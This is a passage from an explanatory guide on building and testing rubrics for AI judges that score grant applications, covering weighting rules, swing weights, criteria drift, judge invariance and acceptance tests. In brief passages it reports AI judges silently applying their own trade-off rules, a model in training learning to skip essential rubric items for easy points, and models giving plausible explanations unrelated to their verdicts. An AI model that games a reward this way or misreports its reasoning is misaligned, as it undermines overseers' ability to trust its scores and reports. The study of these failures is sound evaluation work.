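The experiments in which students listed their objectives support the same conclusion, so the officer should write the first version herself, with colleagues who have seen finished projects. A model can then look for bundled items, overlaps and undefined words, and suggest good applications that the wording would reject. It could also try to write a worthless application that earns full marks. She should approve each change separately, because a small change in wording can alter the foundation's standard.

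### What splitting loses

Yang and colleagues describe a common objection to rubrics, that the quality of complex work may not divide cleanly into separate criteria. An application could name a mechanic in every village and budget for spare parts, and each item would look fine to a judge who read it alone. The application could still fail because none of the mechanics has worked on that type of pump.

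There is some evidence that AI judges have this problem. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judges that split an answer into small parts with judges that apply a rubric to the whole answer. On one dataset, judging the whole answer was more accurate for all four models, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points, and most of the difference came from cases labeled "partial". Judging the whole was also more accurate on a second dataset, but splitting did at least as well on a third. Chen and colleagues note that splitting can make omissions harder to detect, because a judge that checks the parts one by one may never check for what is missing.

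They also cite a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, some standard exists that does not correlate with the list's scores. Because the proof covers every possible task, it is a good argument against using one rubric for every task but a weak one against using a rubric for a single grant programme.

If an AI judge reads the whole rubric at once, its impression of one criterion could affect its verdicts on the others. For example, a beautifully written introduction could raise its verdicts on the budget and the team. To avoid such halo effects, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its AI judges take one criterion at a time in its main tests, as earlier research recommends.

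The officer can assess part of an application's overall quality by writing items about how its parts fit together, such as "The people named for repairs have worked on the type of pump in the plan". She will not think of every such connection, so after the AI has scored the items, a colleague should read each application near the funding line in full and write down anything important that the items missed. This note should accompany the score without changing it, because adding points for a general impression would again reward polished prose.

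## Setting weights and rules for conflicts between criteria

Suppose the officer can fund one more grant and has two applications to choose from. A mobile clinic would serve a slightly poorer district and has strong local backing, but it has a weak plan and a new team. A literacy programme has a sound plan and an experienced team, but there is little evidence in its application that residents want it. The AI judge has scored both on a scale from 0, the weakest application in the round, to 100, the strongest.

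| | Need | Feasibility | Record | Community support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 90 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Literacy programme | 50 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

If every score is right, the officer can award the grant from the scores alone when one application is at least as good as the others on every criterion and better on at least one. Decision analysts call this dominance, and it is rare according to *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British government manual. In all other cases, the officer also needs a rule for conflicts between criteria.

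### Four rules for the same two applications

The most common rule is a weighted sum. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, the weights add up to 1, and an application with scores sⱼ gets the total:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The officer divided 100 points among her criteria, giving 30 to need, 25 to feasibility, 20 to record and 25 to community support. With these weights, the clinic wins 67 to 61.

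She based her weights on how much each criterion matters in general. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, argue that such weights have no clear meaning, because a sensible weight also depends on how much the options differ. Suppose the need score is based on the local poverty rate, and every applicant this round comes from a district where 55 to 65 per cent of households are poor. The clinic's 40-point lead on need then represents only four percentage points of poverty, while the literacy programme's 40-point lead on feasibility could be the difference between a plan that will probably work and one that probably won't.

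Swing weighting takes these ranges into account. It has three steps:

1. The officer imagines an application with the worst level in the round on every criterion. She chooses the one criterion she would most like to move from worst to best. She picks feasibility, which gets 100 points.
2. She compares every other move with that one. Going from the worst record to the best seems 60 per cent as valuable, so record gets 60 points. Support gets 50 and need gets 40.
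3. She divides each figure by the total of 250. The weights are 0.40 for feasibility, 0.24 for record, 0.20 for support and 0.16 for need.

The literacy programme now wins by 67.2 to 58.4. The officer cares about poverty as much as before, but it barely varies among this round's applicants. In a round where poverty ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, she would have to set the weights again. Although the method is easy to explain, Parnell and Trainor found that students who said they understood it went back to judging by general importance when weighting things they thought they knew well. A colleague should therefore describe the actual worst and best applications when asking the questions.

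If the officer can only rank the moves, a standard formula turns the ranking into weights. For four criteria, the weights are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. *Multi-criteria analysis* cites simulations in which these weights identified the best option 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and when they didn't, the chosen option was only slightly worse.

A weighted sum lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. A minimum requirement prevents this by removing every application that scores below a set level on one criterion. If the officer requires evidence that residents want the project, meaning a support score of at least 50 in this round, the literacy programme is eliminated and the clinic wins. If she also requires 50 for feasibility, she funds neither. A minimum of 50 removes an application that scores 49 but keeps one that scores 51, so she should set minimums only for defects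 that nothing could excuse, and have a colleague check applications that narrowly miss a minimum.

A priority order means comparing applications on the most important criterion and considering the next one only if they tie. The literacy programme wins if feasibility comes first. If need comes first, the clinic wins, and would do so even if it led on need by only one point.

| Rule | Clinic | Literacy programme | Winner |
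|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for general importance | 67 | 61 | Clinic |
| Swing weights | 58.4 | 67.2 | Literacy programme |
| Swing weights, with at least 50 for support | 58.4 | Rejected | Clinic |
| Priority order, feasibility first | 40 | 80 | Literacy programme |
| Priority order, need first | 90 | 50 | Clinic |

Treating small gaps as ties in a priority order can produce a circular ranking. Suppose need comes first, gaps of less than 10 points count as ties, and feasibility breaks them. Application A scores 60 for need and 30 for feasibility, B scores 54 and 60, and C scores 48 and 90. B beats A and C beats B on feasibility, because their need scores are only 6 points apart, but A beats C because its need score is 12 points higher. Sorting need into fixed bands, such as high, medium and low, avoids this problem.

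A weighted sum also requires that the officer be able to score each criterion without knowing the scores on the others. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a trifle, which people enjoy for the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up the amounts would not predict which trifle they prefer. If the officer values community support only when the plan can work, she has the same problem. She could combine the two criteria into one, or set a minimum for feasibility and add up the scores only for applications that meet it.

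### When the weights leave the winner open

The officer may be unsure of her exact weights but fairly sure of their limits. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* proposes a test for this situation: the rubric supports a winner only if every permitted set of weights favours the same option. In this example, the clinic's lead over the literacy programme is:

40 × need − 40 × feasibility − 30 × record + 40 × support

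where each word stands for that criterion's weight. Suppose she would accept any weights between 0.15 and 0.40 that add up to 1. The lead is largest, at 17.5 points, when feasibility and record get 0.15 each. It is smallest, at −13 points, when feasibility gets 0.40 and record gets 0.30. Some permitted weights favour each project, so the rubric supports neither.

She does not have to settle every weight to get an answer. If she fixes feasibility at 0.40, the literacy programme beats the clinic by 2.5 to 13 points, whatever weights she gives the other three criteria within her limits.

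A careful AI judge would report that the winner is still undecided. TradeoffBench, the benchmark in the same November 2026 paper, tests whether judges do this. It uses small tasks, such as finding the larger of two numbers, and five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judges received an exact list of which answer was ahead on each criterion, so they did not have to read the answers. The instructions told them to pick a winner only if the other answer was ahead on no criterion, and not to invent weights or count which answer won more criteria.

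The researchers tested six open-weight (downloadable) models without step-by-step reasoning. All six correctly handled every pair that had no conflict. Of the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, Mistral-Small-24B still picked a winner in 9 per cent and GLM-4-9B in 81 per cent, with the other four in between.

Many of these choices depended more on the order of the answers than on values. When the researchers swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B picked whichever came first both times in 766 of the conflicts. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all of them went to the answer that won on more criteria, which the instructions had forbidden. Counting criteria gives them equal weights, so a judge that does this would double the influence of any criterion the officer happened to split in two.

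Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the scores were exact. Three open-weight models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of pairs with conflicts. They also judged every pair without conflicts correctly, so they were not just refusing to choose.

Reading real text without a rule was harder. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked an unsupported winner in 400 attempts. With no instruction about trade-offs, it did so 176 times out of 400. In 119 of those cases (29.8 per cent of all attempts), it didn't state its assumption about the trade-off, although its own scores for the criteria showed the conflict. The two conditions also required different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. The tasks are artificial, and the rates could be quite different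 for grant applications. Still, this is good evidence that a strong model can follow a conflict rule and may apply its own without saying so if it isn't given one.

Narrower limits on the weights settle more cases, but the additional verdicts are less reliable. The researchers applied several sets of limits to 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated AI models on four criteria and named an overall winner. Dominance alone settled 78.0 per cent of them, perhaps because people who like a model rate it highly on everything. Limiting each weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 raised the figure to 80.5 per cent. Where people had a clear preference, the verdict contradicted it in 3.9 per cent of the newly settled cases and 0.9 per cent of those settled by dominance.

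In another version, the weight for trust, ethics and safety could be up to 0.55, and a case stayed open if that criterion alone favoured one model while the other three favoured its rival. The officer could protect feasibility in the same way and have a colleague decide any open cases.

### When several principals share a rubric

People other than the officer can speak for the foundation. A board member might keep the weights that reflect general importance and fund the clinic, while the officer uses swing weights and funds the literacy programme.

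Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure for groups. Each member privately divides 100 points among the criteria, based on how important each criterion is and how much the options differ on it. People with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on a ranking. Members then vote on weights consistent with that ranking, average them, and repeat the discussion if large differences remain. If some disagreement persists, the analysts record it and test whether it changes the preferred option. It often doesn't, but in this case it does, so someone with the authority to decide has to choose.

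Even after people agree on weights, a larger disagreement about scores may remain. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* uses a dataset in which four people compared the same AI responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gave an overall preference. The researchers applied only the dominance rule, which uses no weights, first to a person's own scores for the three criteria and then to the average scores of the other three people. In 2,707 comparisons where both versions produced a winner and the person had a clear preference, the result contradicted that preference 0.6 per cent of the time using the person's own scores and 28.8 per cent of the time using the others' averages.

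Averaging was not the cause, since using one other person's scores had much the same effect. The 0.6 per cent figure probably overstates people's consistency, because someone who already prefers a response may score it higher on every criterion. Some of the 28.8 per cent may also be due to carelessness or chance. Even so, people who share criteria and a conflict rule can want different winners because they interpret the same work differently. In the foundation's case, the board member might see a mayor's letter as strong community support and the officer might see it as weak. No set of weights would resolve that disagreement, so the two would have to agree on what counts as support or decide whose interpretation the AI judge should follow.

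The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies, so the foundation should tell them apart before discussing weights. The officer and the board member could each score the same few applications. If their scores match but they prefer different winners, they disagree about the weights or the conflict rule. If their scores differ, they should first revisit the wording and examples of the criteria.

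Inferring each person's weights from a few choices is risky. The researchers tried this with 80 raters, using each rater's choices in up to four comparisons where criteria conflicted. No set of weights fitted the choices of two raters. For the others, the inferred limits on the weights settled 110 more comparisons. Raters had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the inferred limits contradicted it in 16.

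### Weights that hide an essential failure

Experts who write careful criteria can still weight them oddly. Aich and colleagues include miscalibrated weights in their list of rubric faults. They compared the weights in their 60 expert-written rubrics with how essential their simulated panel considered each item. The rank correlation, which they could calculate for 48 of the rubrics, averaged only 0.195. It was negative for 10 of them, meaning that items the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight.

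This is a reason to check those ten rubrics, but it does not prove them wrong. The simulated experts may have missed something the real ones knew. Also, with only five votes per item, many items tie, and one changed vote can alter the ranking.

A second measure is easier to apply to a single rubric. Failure score retention is the largest share of the score that an output can keep after failing one essential item and meeting all the others. If the rubric has no penalties, the formula is:

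Failure score retention = 1 − (smallest weight of an essential item / total weight)

Suppose a rubric has four items weighted 5, 3, 1 and 1, and one of the items weighted 1 is essential, such as "The applicant can legally receive the grant." An applicant who fails only that item still scores 9 out of 10. In an example from Aich and colleagues, a memo has to recommend whether there should be a freeze for an external review. The rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, a reported figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation, so a memo with the wrong recommendation could score 15 out of 16.

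The human-written rubrics had an average retention of 0.95, partly because of their length. If a rubric has ten essential items, at least one must carry a tenth of the weight or less, so an output can fail that item and keep at least 90 per cent of the score. Changing the weights cannot prevent this, but a minimum requirement can, because it rejects an ineligible applicant whatever the total score. Aich and colleagues did not measure such requirements, so a rubric that has them may be sound despite high retention. Without a minimum requirement, a model in training could learn to skip hard essential items and earn easy points elsewhere.

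### When equal weights are good enough

Exact weights often matter very little. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared equal weights with people's own judgments and with regression, which fits weights to past outcomes. The table gives some of the correlations between each method's predictions and the outcomes. The regression correlations come from cases not used to fit the weights.

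| What they predicted | Human judges | Regression | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients' later diagnoses | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Oregon graduate students' later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time and better than regression twice. Regression won on the diagnoses, where the researchers had data on 861 patients. The grade data covered 90 students and the faculty ratings covered 111, only 23 of whom had usable ratings from the admissions committee. Dawes explains that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. Fitted weights are also unstable in small samples. He estimates that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per criterion to do better than equal weights.

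Equal weights work because different weights can produce similar totals, which is also why the officer's stated and fitted weights gave similar scores. Suppose two criteria, X and Y, are uncorrelated and have the same variance. If one person counts X twice and another counts Y twice, their totals still correlate at 0.80.

This holds only if the scores are on comparable scales, more of each criterion is better regardless of the others, and the criteria are not strongly negatively correlated. The correlation between the two people's totals falls to 0.50 if X and Y correlate at −0.5, and to zero if they correlate at −0.8.

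The last condition may well not hold near the funding line. Applications that are strong on everything score well above the line and those that are weak on everything score far below it, so the ones near it often combine a strength with a weakness. Equal weights would give the clinic 65 and the literacy programme 62.5, a lead that a small change in the weights could reverse. So an equal-weight total may rank the whole round well but still be a poor guide to which application should get the last grant.

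Equal weights can also help when people cannot agree. In 1974, the Denver police wanted new ammunition, and civil liberties groups objected to their choice. Two researchers asked policymakers which effects mattered. They named how well a bullet stopped someone from firing back, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how much it endangered bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet that the city council and all the other parties accepted. It was better than the existing bullet on all three, so it would have ranked higher under any positive weights. Much of the success probably came from asking policymakers about values and ballistics experts about bullets.

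The officer can reasonably start with equal weights if she gives them to the four aspects of an application rather than to individual items. She should use different weights where the swing questions have a clear answer, and keep any minimum requirements outside the weighted sum.

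## Testing and revising the criteria on real cases

The officer now has a rubric with written criteria, weights and a few minimum requirements. A rubric can read well and still reject good projects, so she should try it on past applications before the AI judge scores a live round. She and the judge grade the same applications separately, and their disagreements point to faults in the rubric, the judge or her grading.

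### Grading separately and sorting the disagreements

The officer can work through six steps:

1. She chooses past applications to test on, including some near the funding line and some unusual ones. She locks most of them away for a final test and splits the rest into batches of about 15.
2. She reads each application in the first batch and writes down whether she would fund it, with a one-line reason. Then she gives a verdict on each item of the rubric.
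3. The AI judge grades the same batch by the rubric and quotes a passage for each verdict.
4. A colleague lists the disagreements and sorts them by cause.
5. The officer revises the rubric and repeats the process on a fresh batch.
6. She stops when a fresh batch gives her no new criterion and no change of wording that would alter a decision.

She makes her overall decision before opening the rubric because reading it first would draw her attention away from whatever it omits. She also grades before seeing the judge's verdicts, since they could influence hers, as SAGE's drafts may have influenced its reviewers.

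The fresh batch matters because the officer could make a rubric fit any 15 applications by adding enough exceptions. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist for people who use AI judges. It covers whether the test included hard cases, whether the users changed their criteria after adjusting the judge, and what made them stop. If the officer sets her stopping rule before she starts, she is less likely to stop at the first flattering result.

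| Cause of the disagreement | Example | What gives it away | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | She rejects a clinic because the only road to it floods for four months a year. | Her reason matches no item. | Add an item or widen an existing one. |
| Unclear wording | The judge counts the mayor's office as a "local organisation" and she does not. | Both verdicts fit the words. | Reword the item or add an example. |
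| Judge error | The judge reports that nobody will do repairs, but an annex names two mechanics. | The application contradicts the verdict. | Keep the item, and change the judge's instructions or give the item to a person. |
| Principal's slip | She misread the budget, or gave credit for good prose. | She withdraws her verdict when she rereads the page. | Correct her grade and leave the rubric alone. |

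Unclear wording is easy to mistake for an error by the judge. The colleague can check by showing the item and the relevant page to someone who knows neither verdict. If that person reads the item as the judge did, the wording is at fault. If they read it as the officer did, the judge probably made a mistake, although the reader and the officer may share an unwritten assumption that everyone in the office makes.

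### What revision achieved in a study of software fixes

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) measured how much revising the criteria can help an AI judge evaluate AI-written patches, which are changes to a program meant to fix a bug. A patch can pass the automatic test for a bug without fixing it. For each bug, an AI model drafted a rubric from the bug report and a known correct fix, and two engineers reviewed and revised it. An AI judge then used the rubric to label patches as valid or invalid. Three engineers labelled the same 115 patches and settled their differences by discussion.

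The formula for Cohen's kappa, the study's measure of agreement beyond chance, is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree. The chance level, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 0 when the raters agree only at the chance level.

With the revised rubrics, the judge agreed with the engineers on 90 of the 115 patches, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.78. The engineers called 38 per cent of the patches valid and the judge called 55 per cent valid. Random labels in those proportions would agree 49 per cent of the time (0.38 × 0.55 + 0.62 × 0.45 = 0.49). Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.57. The counts in the table follow from the rates that Shi and colleagues report.

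| | Draft rubrics | Revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Valid patches accepted, out of 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Invalid patches accepted, out of 71 | 19 | 22 |
| Agreement with the engineers | 70% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.57 |

On the 81 patches that all three engineers had labelled the same way from the start, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.75.

The whole gain came from accepting more valid patches. The judge also accepted slightly more invalid ones. This fits the engineers' edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts they reviewed, deleting something in 39 and adding something in only 3. Most often, they removed a requirement that a good fix did not need, such as "changes must be minimal". In ten rubrics, they loosened requirements that only the known fix could meet. The drafts' main fault was therefore contamination. The officer's own draft will probably omit criteria instead, since people tend to leave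 out about half of their criteria when they list them.

Part of the improvement came from the design of the test, because the engineers used the revised rubrics when they labelled the patches. The judge with a revised rubric was therefore following the same instructions as the engineers, while the judge with a draft was not. The rise in kappa is good evidence that the judge can apply a rubric much as people do, but weaker evidence that the revised rubrics describe a valid patch better than the drafts do.

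An earlier trial by the same team shows how strongly a rubric can steer the person using it. Three engineers each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and labelled 52 patches. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Each engineer then relabelled the patches with a colleague's rubric, and kappa between the same engineer's two sets of labels was 0.35 to 0.49. When two engineers used the same rubric, kappa was 0.53 to 0.84. This is another reason for the officer to write down her overall decision before she opens the rubric.

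Shi and colleagues also sorted the disagreements in the main study by cause. The engineers had initially disagreed with one another about 34 patches, and the judge disagreed with their final labels on 25.

| Cause | Among the engineers | Judge against the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 15 | 10 |
| Differed over changes that the fix did not need | 9 | 9 |
| Ambiguous rubric | 8 | 6 |
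| Differed over whether the code was correct | 2 | 0 |

Overlooked requirements were the largest group in both columns, so an officer who blamed the judge for every disagreement would often be wrong. The disputes over unneeded changes came from a missing rule, and the researchers propose a general rule that would make such patches invalid. The engineers had also disagreed about 14 of the 22 invalid patches that the judge accepted, so the judge is likely to go wrong on cases that divide the officer and her colleagues.

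### Criteria drift

The officer's criteria will probably change while she grades. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a tool for checking a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. A model then writes several checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an AI judge. While the user waits, the tool shows them outputs to mark as good or bad, then keeps the checks that best match these marks. A report card gives the share of bad outputs the checks catch and the share of good outputs they wrongly reject.

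Nine people who used language models in their work tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Even those who graded a few outputs before choosing any criteria refined their criteria as they graded more, and went back to change earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs.

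Nine people is a small sample for such a strong conclusion. The participants' own data might have been confidential, so the researchers supplied the task, which meant nobody came to it with a settled standard. An officer with years of experience may change her mind less. Still, the result fits the evidence that people's first lists of criteria are incomplete.

Later tools assume that criteria will change. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a person write a rubric, assess a text with it and revise the rubric in light of the result. The system also scores the rubric against a rubric for rubrics and suggests improvements. In experiments with 48 people revising texts and 36 writing rubrics, it improved the work more than simpler systems did, and people felt more in control. Six others used it for both tasks on writing of their own choice. The quality scores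 came mainly from an AI judge, and two human experts' ratings broadly supported them. A rubric for rubrics can detect vague wording or badly spaced levels, but a rubric that omits an important criterion, such as community support, could still get full marks.

iRULER lets a user ask why a text received its level and why it did not receive a higher one, which would help the officer sort disagreements. If the judge answers that the letter came from the mayor and not from residents, she knows how it read the item. She should still check the answer against the application, because a model can give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its verdict.

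In an organisation, criteria can change for many reasons at once. The chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues followed introduced, revised and retired criteria during the project. Its developers met a representative of the teaching centre twice a week and regularly discussed changes to the rubric. The team combined the consultants' input with the developers' judgment and an AI judge's scores, and had to decide how to resolve disagreements and when to ask an expert instead of the AI judge. The consultants also grew tired of repetitive tasks. A consultant who relaxes a criterion may have learned something from the outputs, grown tired, or given in to the AI judge's scores. The record should therefore include what each person thought before seeing the scores.

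### How much scientists' ratings move

People can also apply the same criteria differently from one month to the next. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas in their own field, then rated a second set of seven about three weeks later. Six ideas in each set came from an AI. The seventh came from a recent paper and was the same both times, though nobody told the researchers this.

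The researchers' ratings of the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of only 0.586. A single researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale for the change to be confidently distinguished from ordinary inconsistency. Ratings of the idea's clarity were among the least stable, with a weighted kappa of 0.28.

Zhang and colleagues used a form of policy capturing to estimate how much weight the researchers in their study gave to each of eight qualities, such as originality and feasibility. The weights were about the same in both rounds, so the researchers seem to have kept the same priorities but applied them inconsistently. However, the eight qualities were fixed in advance, so the study could not detect whether a researcher had started to care about something new, which is the kind of change EvalGen's users reported.

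Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match each researcher's first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The adjusted evaluator agreed better with the first ratings, but its apparent gains disappeared once the analysis accounted for changes in how the researchers rated the repeated idea. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system tuned to one set of ratings may be fitting a temporary mood.

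The size of that correction is uncertain. The repeated idea gained 0.44 points on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift. The evidence that individual ratings are unstable is stronger, and that instability matters more to the officer. If she adjusts the rubric until the judge reproduces the grades she gave one afternoon, she will partly be fitting it to her own inconsistency.

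### Discovery or contamination

Suppose the officer reads an application for vaccine refrigerators, realises that her rubric doesn't cover whether a village has reliable electricity, and adds an item. It seems natural to call this a discovery, because she always wanted projects to work and had never pictured them failing this way. On this view, drift is how a tacit standard becomes explicit, and a rubric that stayed the same through a hundred applications would suggest that nobody was paying attention. Polanyi's argument that definitions ultimately depend on pointing to instances supports this view.

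Suppose she then reads thirty applications in the same smooth style, apparently polished with AI, and begins to enjoy the clumsy ones. She adds the criterion "The application is in the applicant's own voice." She is reacting to the batch, and the foundation has never cared about voice. A run of weak applications could also make an average one look strong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing different AI ideas in each round may have shifted people's baseline, though the quality of the ideas shown just before a repeated idea had no detectable effect on its rating. On this view, drift lets the outputs influence the standard used to judge them. The danger is greatest when the outputs come from the system under test, because its usual faults then determine which criteria people think of.

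Both things happen, and the person whose criteria change may be unable to tell which one happened, since people often explain their judgments with whatever reason sounds plausible. The best policy is to treat every change as a proposal and test it. The officer should be able to give a reason for the new item that does not mention the batch, and a colleague who has not read the batch should find that reason convincing. The officer should then apply the item to applications she graded earlier and ask whether she would defend the new results. The electricity item would probably pass all three tests, but the item about the applicant's voice would probably fail the first, and it would certainly look odd when it lowered the grade of a well-run project from five years ago.

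Versioning makes such tests possible. The officer numbers and dates each version of the rubric, and for every change she records the old and new wording, the application that prompted it and her reason. If a later batch makes her want to reverse a change, the record will show that she is returning to wording she had already replaced.

Regrading old applications shows whether her strictness has changed. She can mix ten applications from the first batch into a later batch and grade them without looking at her old grades. Given how much the scientists' ratings varied, one changed grade means little, but an average over ten is steadier. If her inconsistency is like theirs and independent from one application to the next, a shift in the average of about 4.4 / √10 = 1.4 points would suggest a real change. A gap of several weeks helps, because remembering an application could make her look more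 consistent than she is.

If the officer changes an item halfway through a live round, an AI judge can rescore every application with the new version with little effort. It should do so, because applicants in the same round ought to be scored on the same rubric. But neither versioning nor regrading can show whether the old standard or the new one is right, so someone with authority in the foundation has to choose.

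### Why agreement is not enough

A foundation could run several AI judges and treat their disagreements as a sign of unclear wording. This would save the officer time because no person would have to grade anything. Han and Kim (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026) tested this idea in October with five judges from three companies. They split a rubric into small criteria and had each judge apply them to sample cases. A language model then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most and, for comparison, an equal number of other criteria chosen at random.

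On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges, as intended. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several raters and graded scores, rose by 0.069, from 0.577 to about 0.65. Rewriting random criteria had almost no effect on the judges' agreement. But agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the estimated change was −0.007, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and everyday chats, the procedure did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

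In the grant rubric, for example, suppose half the judges accept the mayor's letter as community support and half do not. A model then rewrites the item to read "Any letter from a local official counts." Now all the judges accept the letter, but the officer would not. Their disagreement showed that the item was unclear, but only the officer could say which reading was right.

Judges can also agree because they all fail to notice the same things. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge is valid only if its verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being judged, and changes after an edit that does. They call the share of verdicts that correctly stay the same invariance, and the share that correctly change sensitivity. A judge that gives every application the same score has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, so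 a study that measures only invariance could not distinguish it from a good judge.

One study tested seven AI judges on deciding whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. A model made small edits to the claims, and three annotators decided whether each edited claim now went further than the evidence allowed. An edit counted as relevant only if at least two of them said yes. The table gives the share of the judges' verdicts that changed after the edits.

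| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions under which the effect occurred | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present a single observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
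| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the tone | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

The judges' average invariance was 0.945, and their average sensitivity was 0.319. They were steady, but they missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. All seven were better at detecting that a claim covered more situations than at detecting that it had become more certain.

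The low sensitivity is partly due to the set-up. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score, chose the cut-off for a changed verdict, and compared the judges at an invariance of at least 0.90. A looser cut-off would have caught more of the relevant changes but also produced more false alarms. Many of the edits changed only a word or two, and removing a word like "may" will rarely change a grant decision. The researchers also had to leave out edits that made a claim longer without adding anything, because the annotators could not agree on whether those edits changed its meaning. The high invariance figure therefore does not cover padding, which is one of the things an officer would most want a judge to ignore.

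The officer can run the same two tests with edits that matter to her. For the first, a colleague improves the prose of a real application without changing any facts. For the second, the colleague leaves the prose alone and changes one fact, such as by deleting the names of the mechanics or replacing "residents chose the site" with "residents will be informed of the site". The item on upkeep or community support should then get a different verdict. Twenty or thirty such pairs would show whether the judge responds to polish and whether it responds to facts. Most of this work doesn't require the officer's judgment, but she should confirm that the factual edits would change her own verdict and the prose edits would not.

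### Judging research proposals

The test closest to the officer's work comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model wrote the proposals. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

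Before the discussion, researchers in one pair agreed with those in the other 53 per cent of the time. After it, they agreed 68 per cent of the time on preferences held with strong confidence. Agreement was always measured between pairs, so the rise could not have come simply from partners giving in to each other. The discussions revealed real disagreements over whether a technique would work, but also mistakes, such as misreading the proposal.

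For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept strong preferences, in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 comparisons. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With so few comparisons, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models were within the range of chance.

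Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability evidently does not guarantee good judgment of proposals.

Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 comparisons between proposals written for different questions. A commenter on *TASTE*'s LessWrong page objects that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This is a fair reason not to treat the researchers' preferences as the truth, but it does less to explain why the researchers agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them.

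In the study of British grant applications, by contrast, a model's scores correlated with individual reviewers' scores almost as well as other reviewers' scores did. Those reviewers barely agreed with one another, so the model had a low standard to match. In TASTE, discussion and the choice of clear cases raised agreement among the human graders, which left more room for a model to fall short of it. This may explain the different results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Still, the officer and a colleague should grade separately and then discuss their grades before she compares her judge with them, because a poor judge may look as good as a person when compared only with first impressions.

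### An acceptance test for the officer

The officer can now open the applications she locked away. Suppose there are 120, and that she and a colleague have graded them separately, discussed their differences and agreed that 60 deserved funding and 60 did not. In the live round, the judge's only power will be to reject an application before anyone reads it in full. Applications it doesn't reject will go to human reviewers with the judge's item scores attached.

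She sets the pass marks before she runs the test. The ones below are illustrative, and no study supports these exact numbers.

| Check | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a good application | The 60 that deserved funding | None |
| Passes on a weak application | The 60 that did not | No more than 20 |
| Agrees on individual items | 30 applications that the officer and a colleague have both graded item by item | The judge's kappa with the officer is at least as high as the colleague's |
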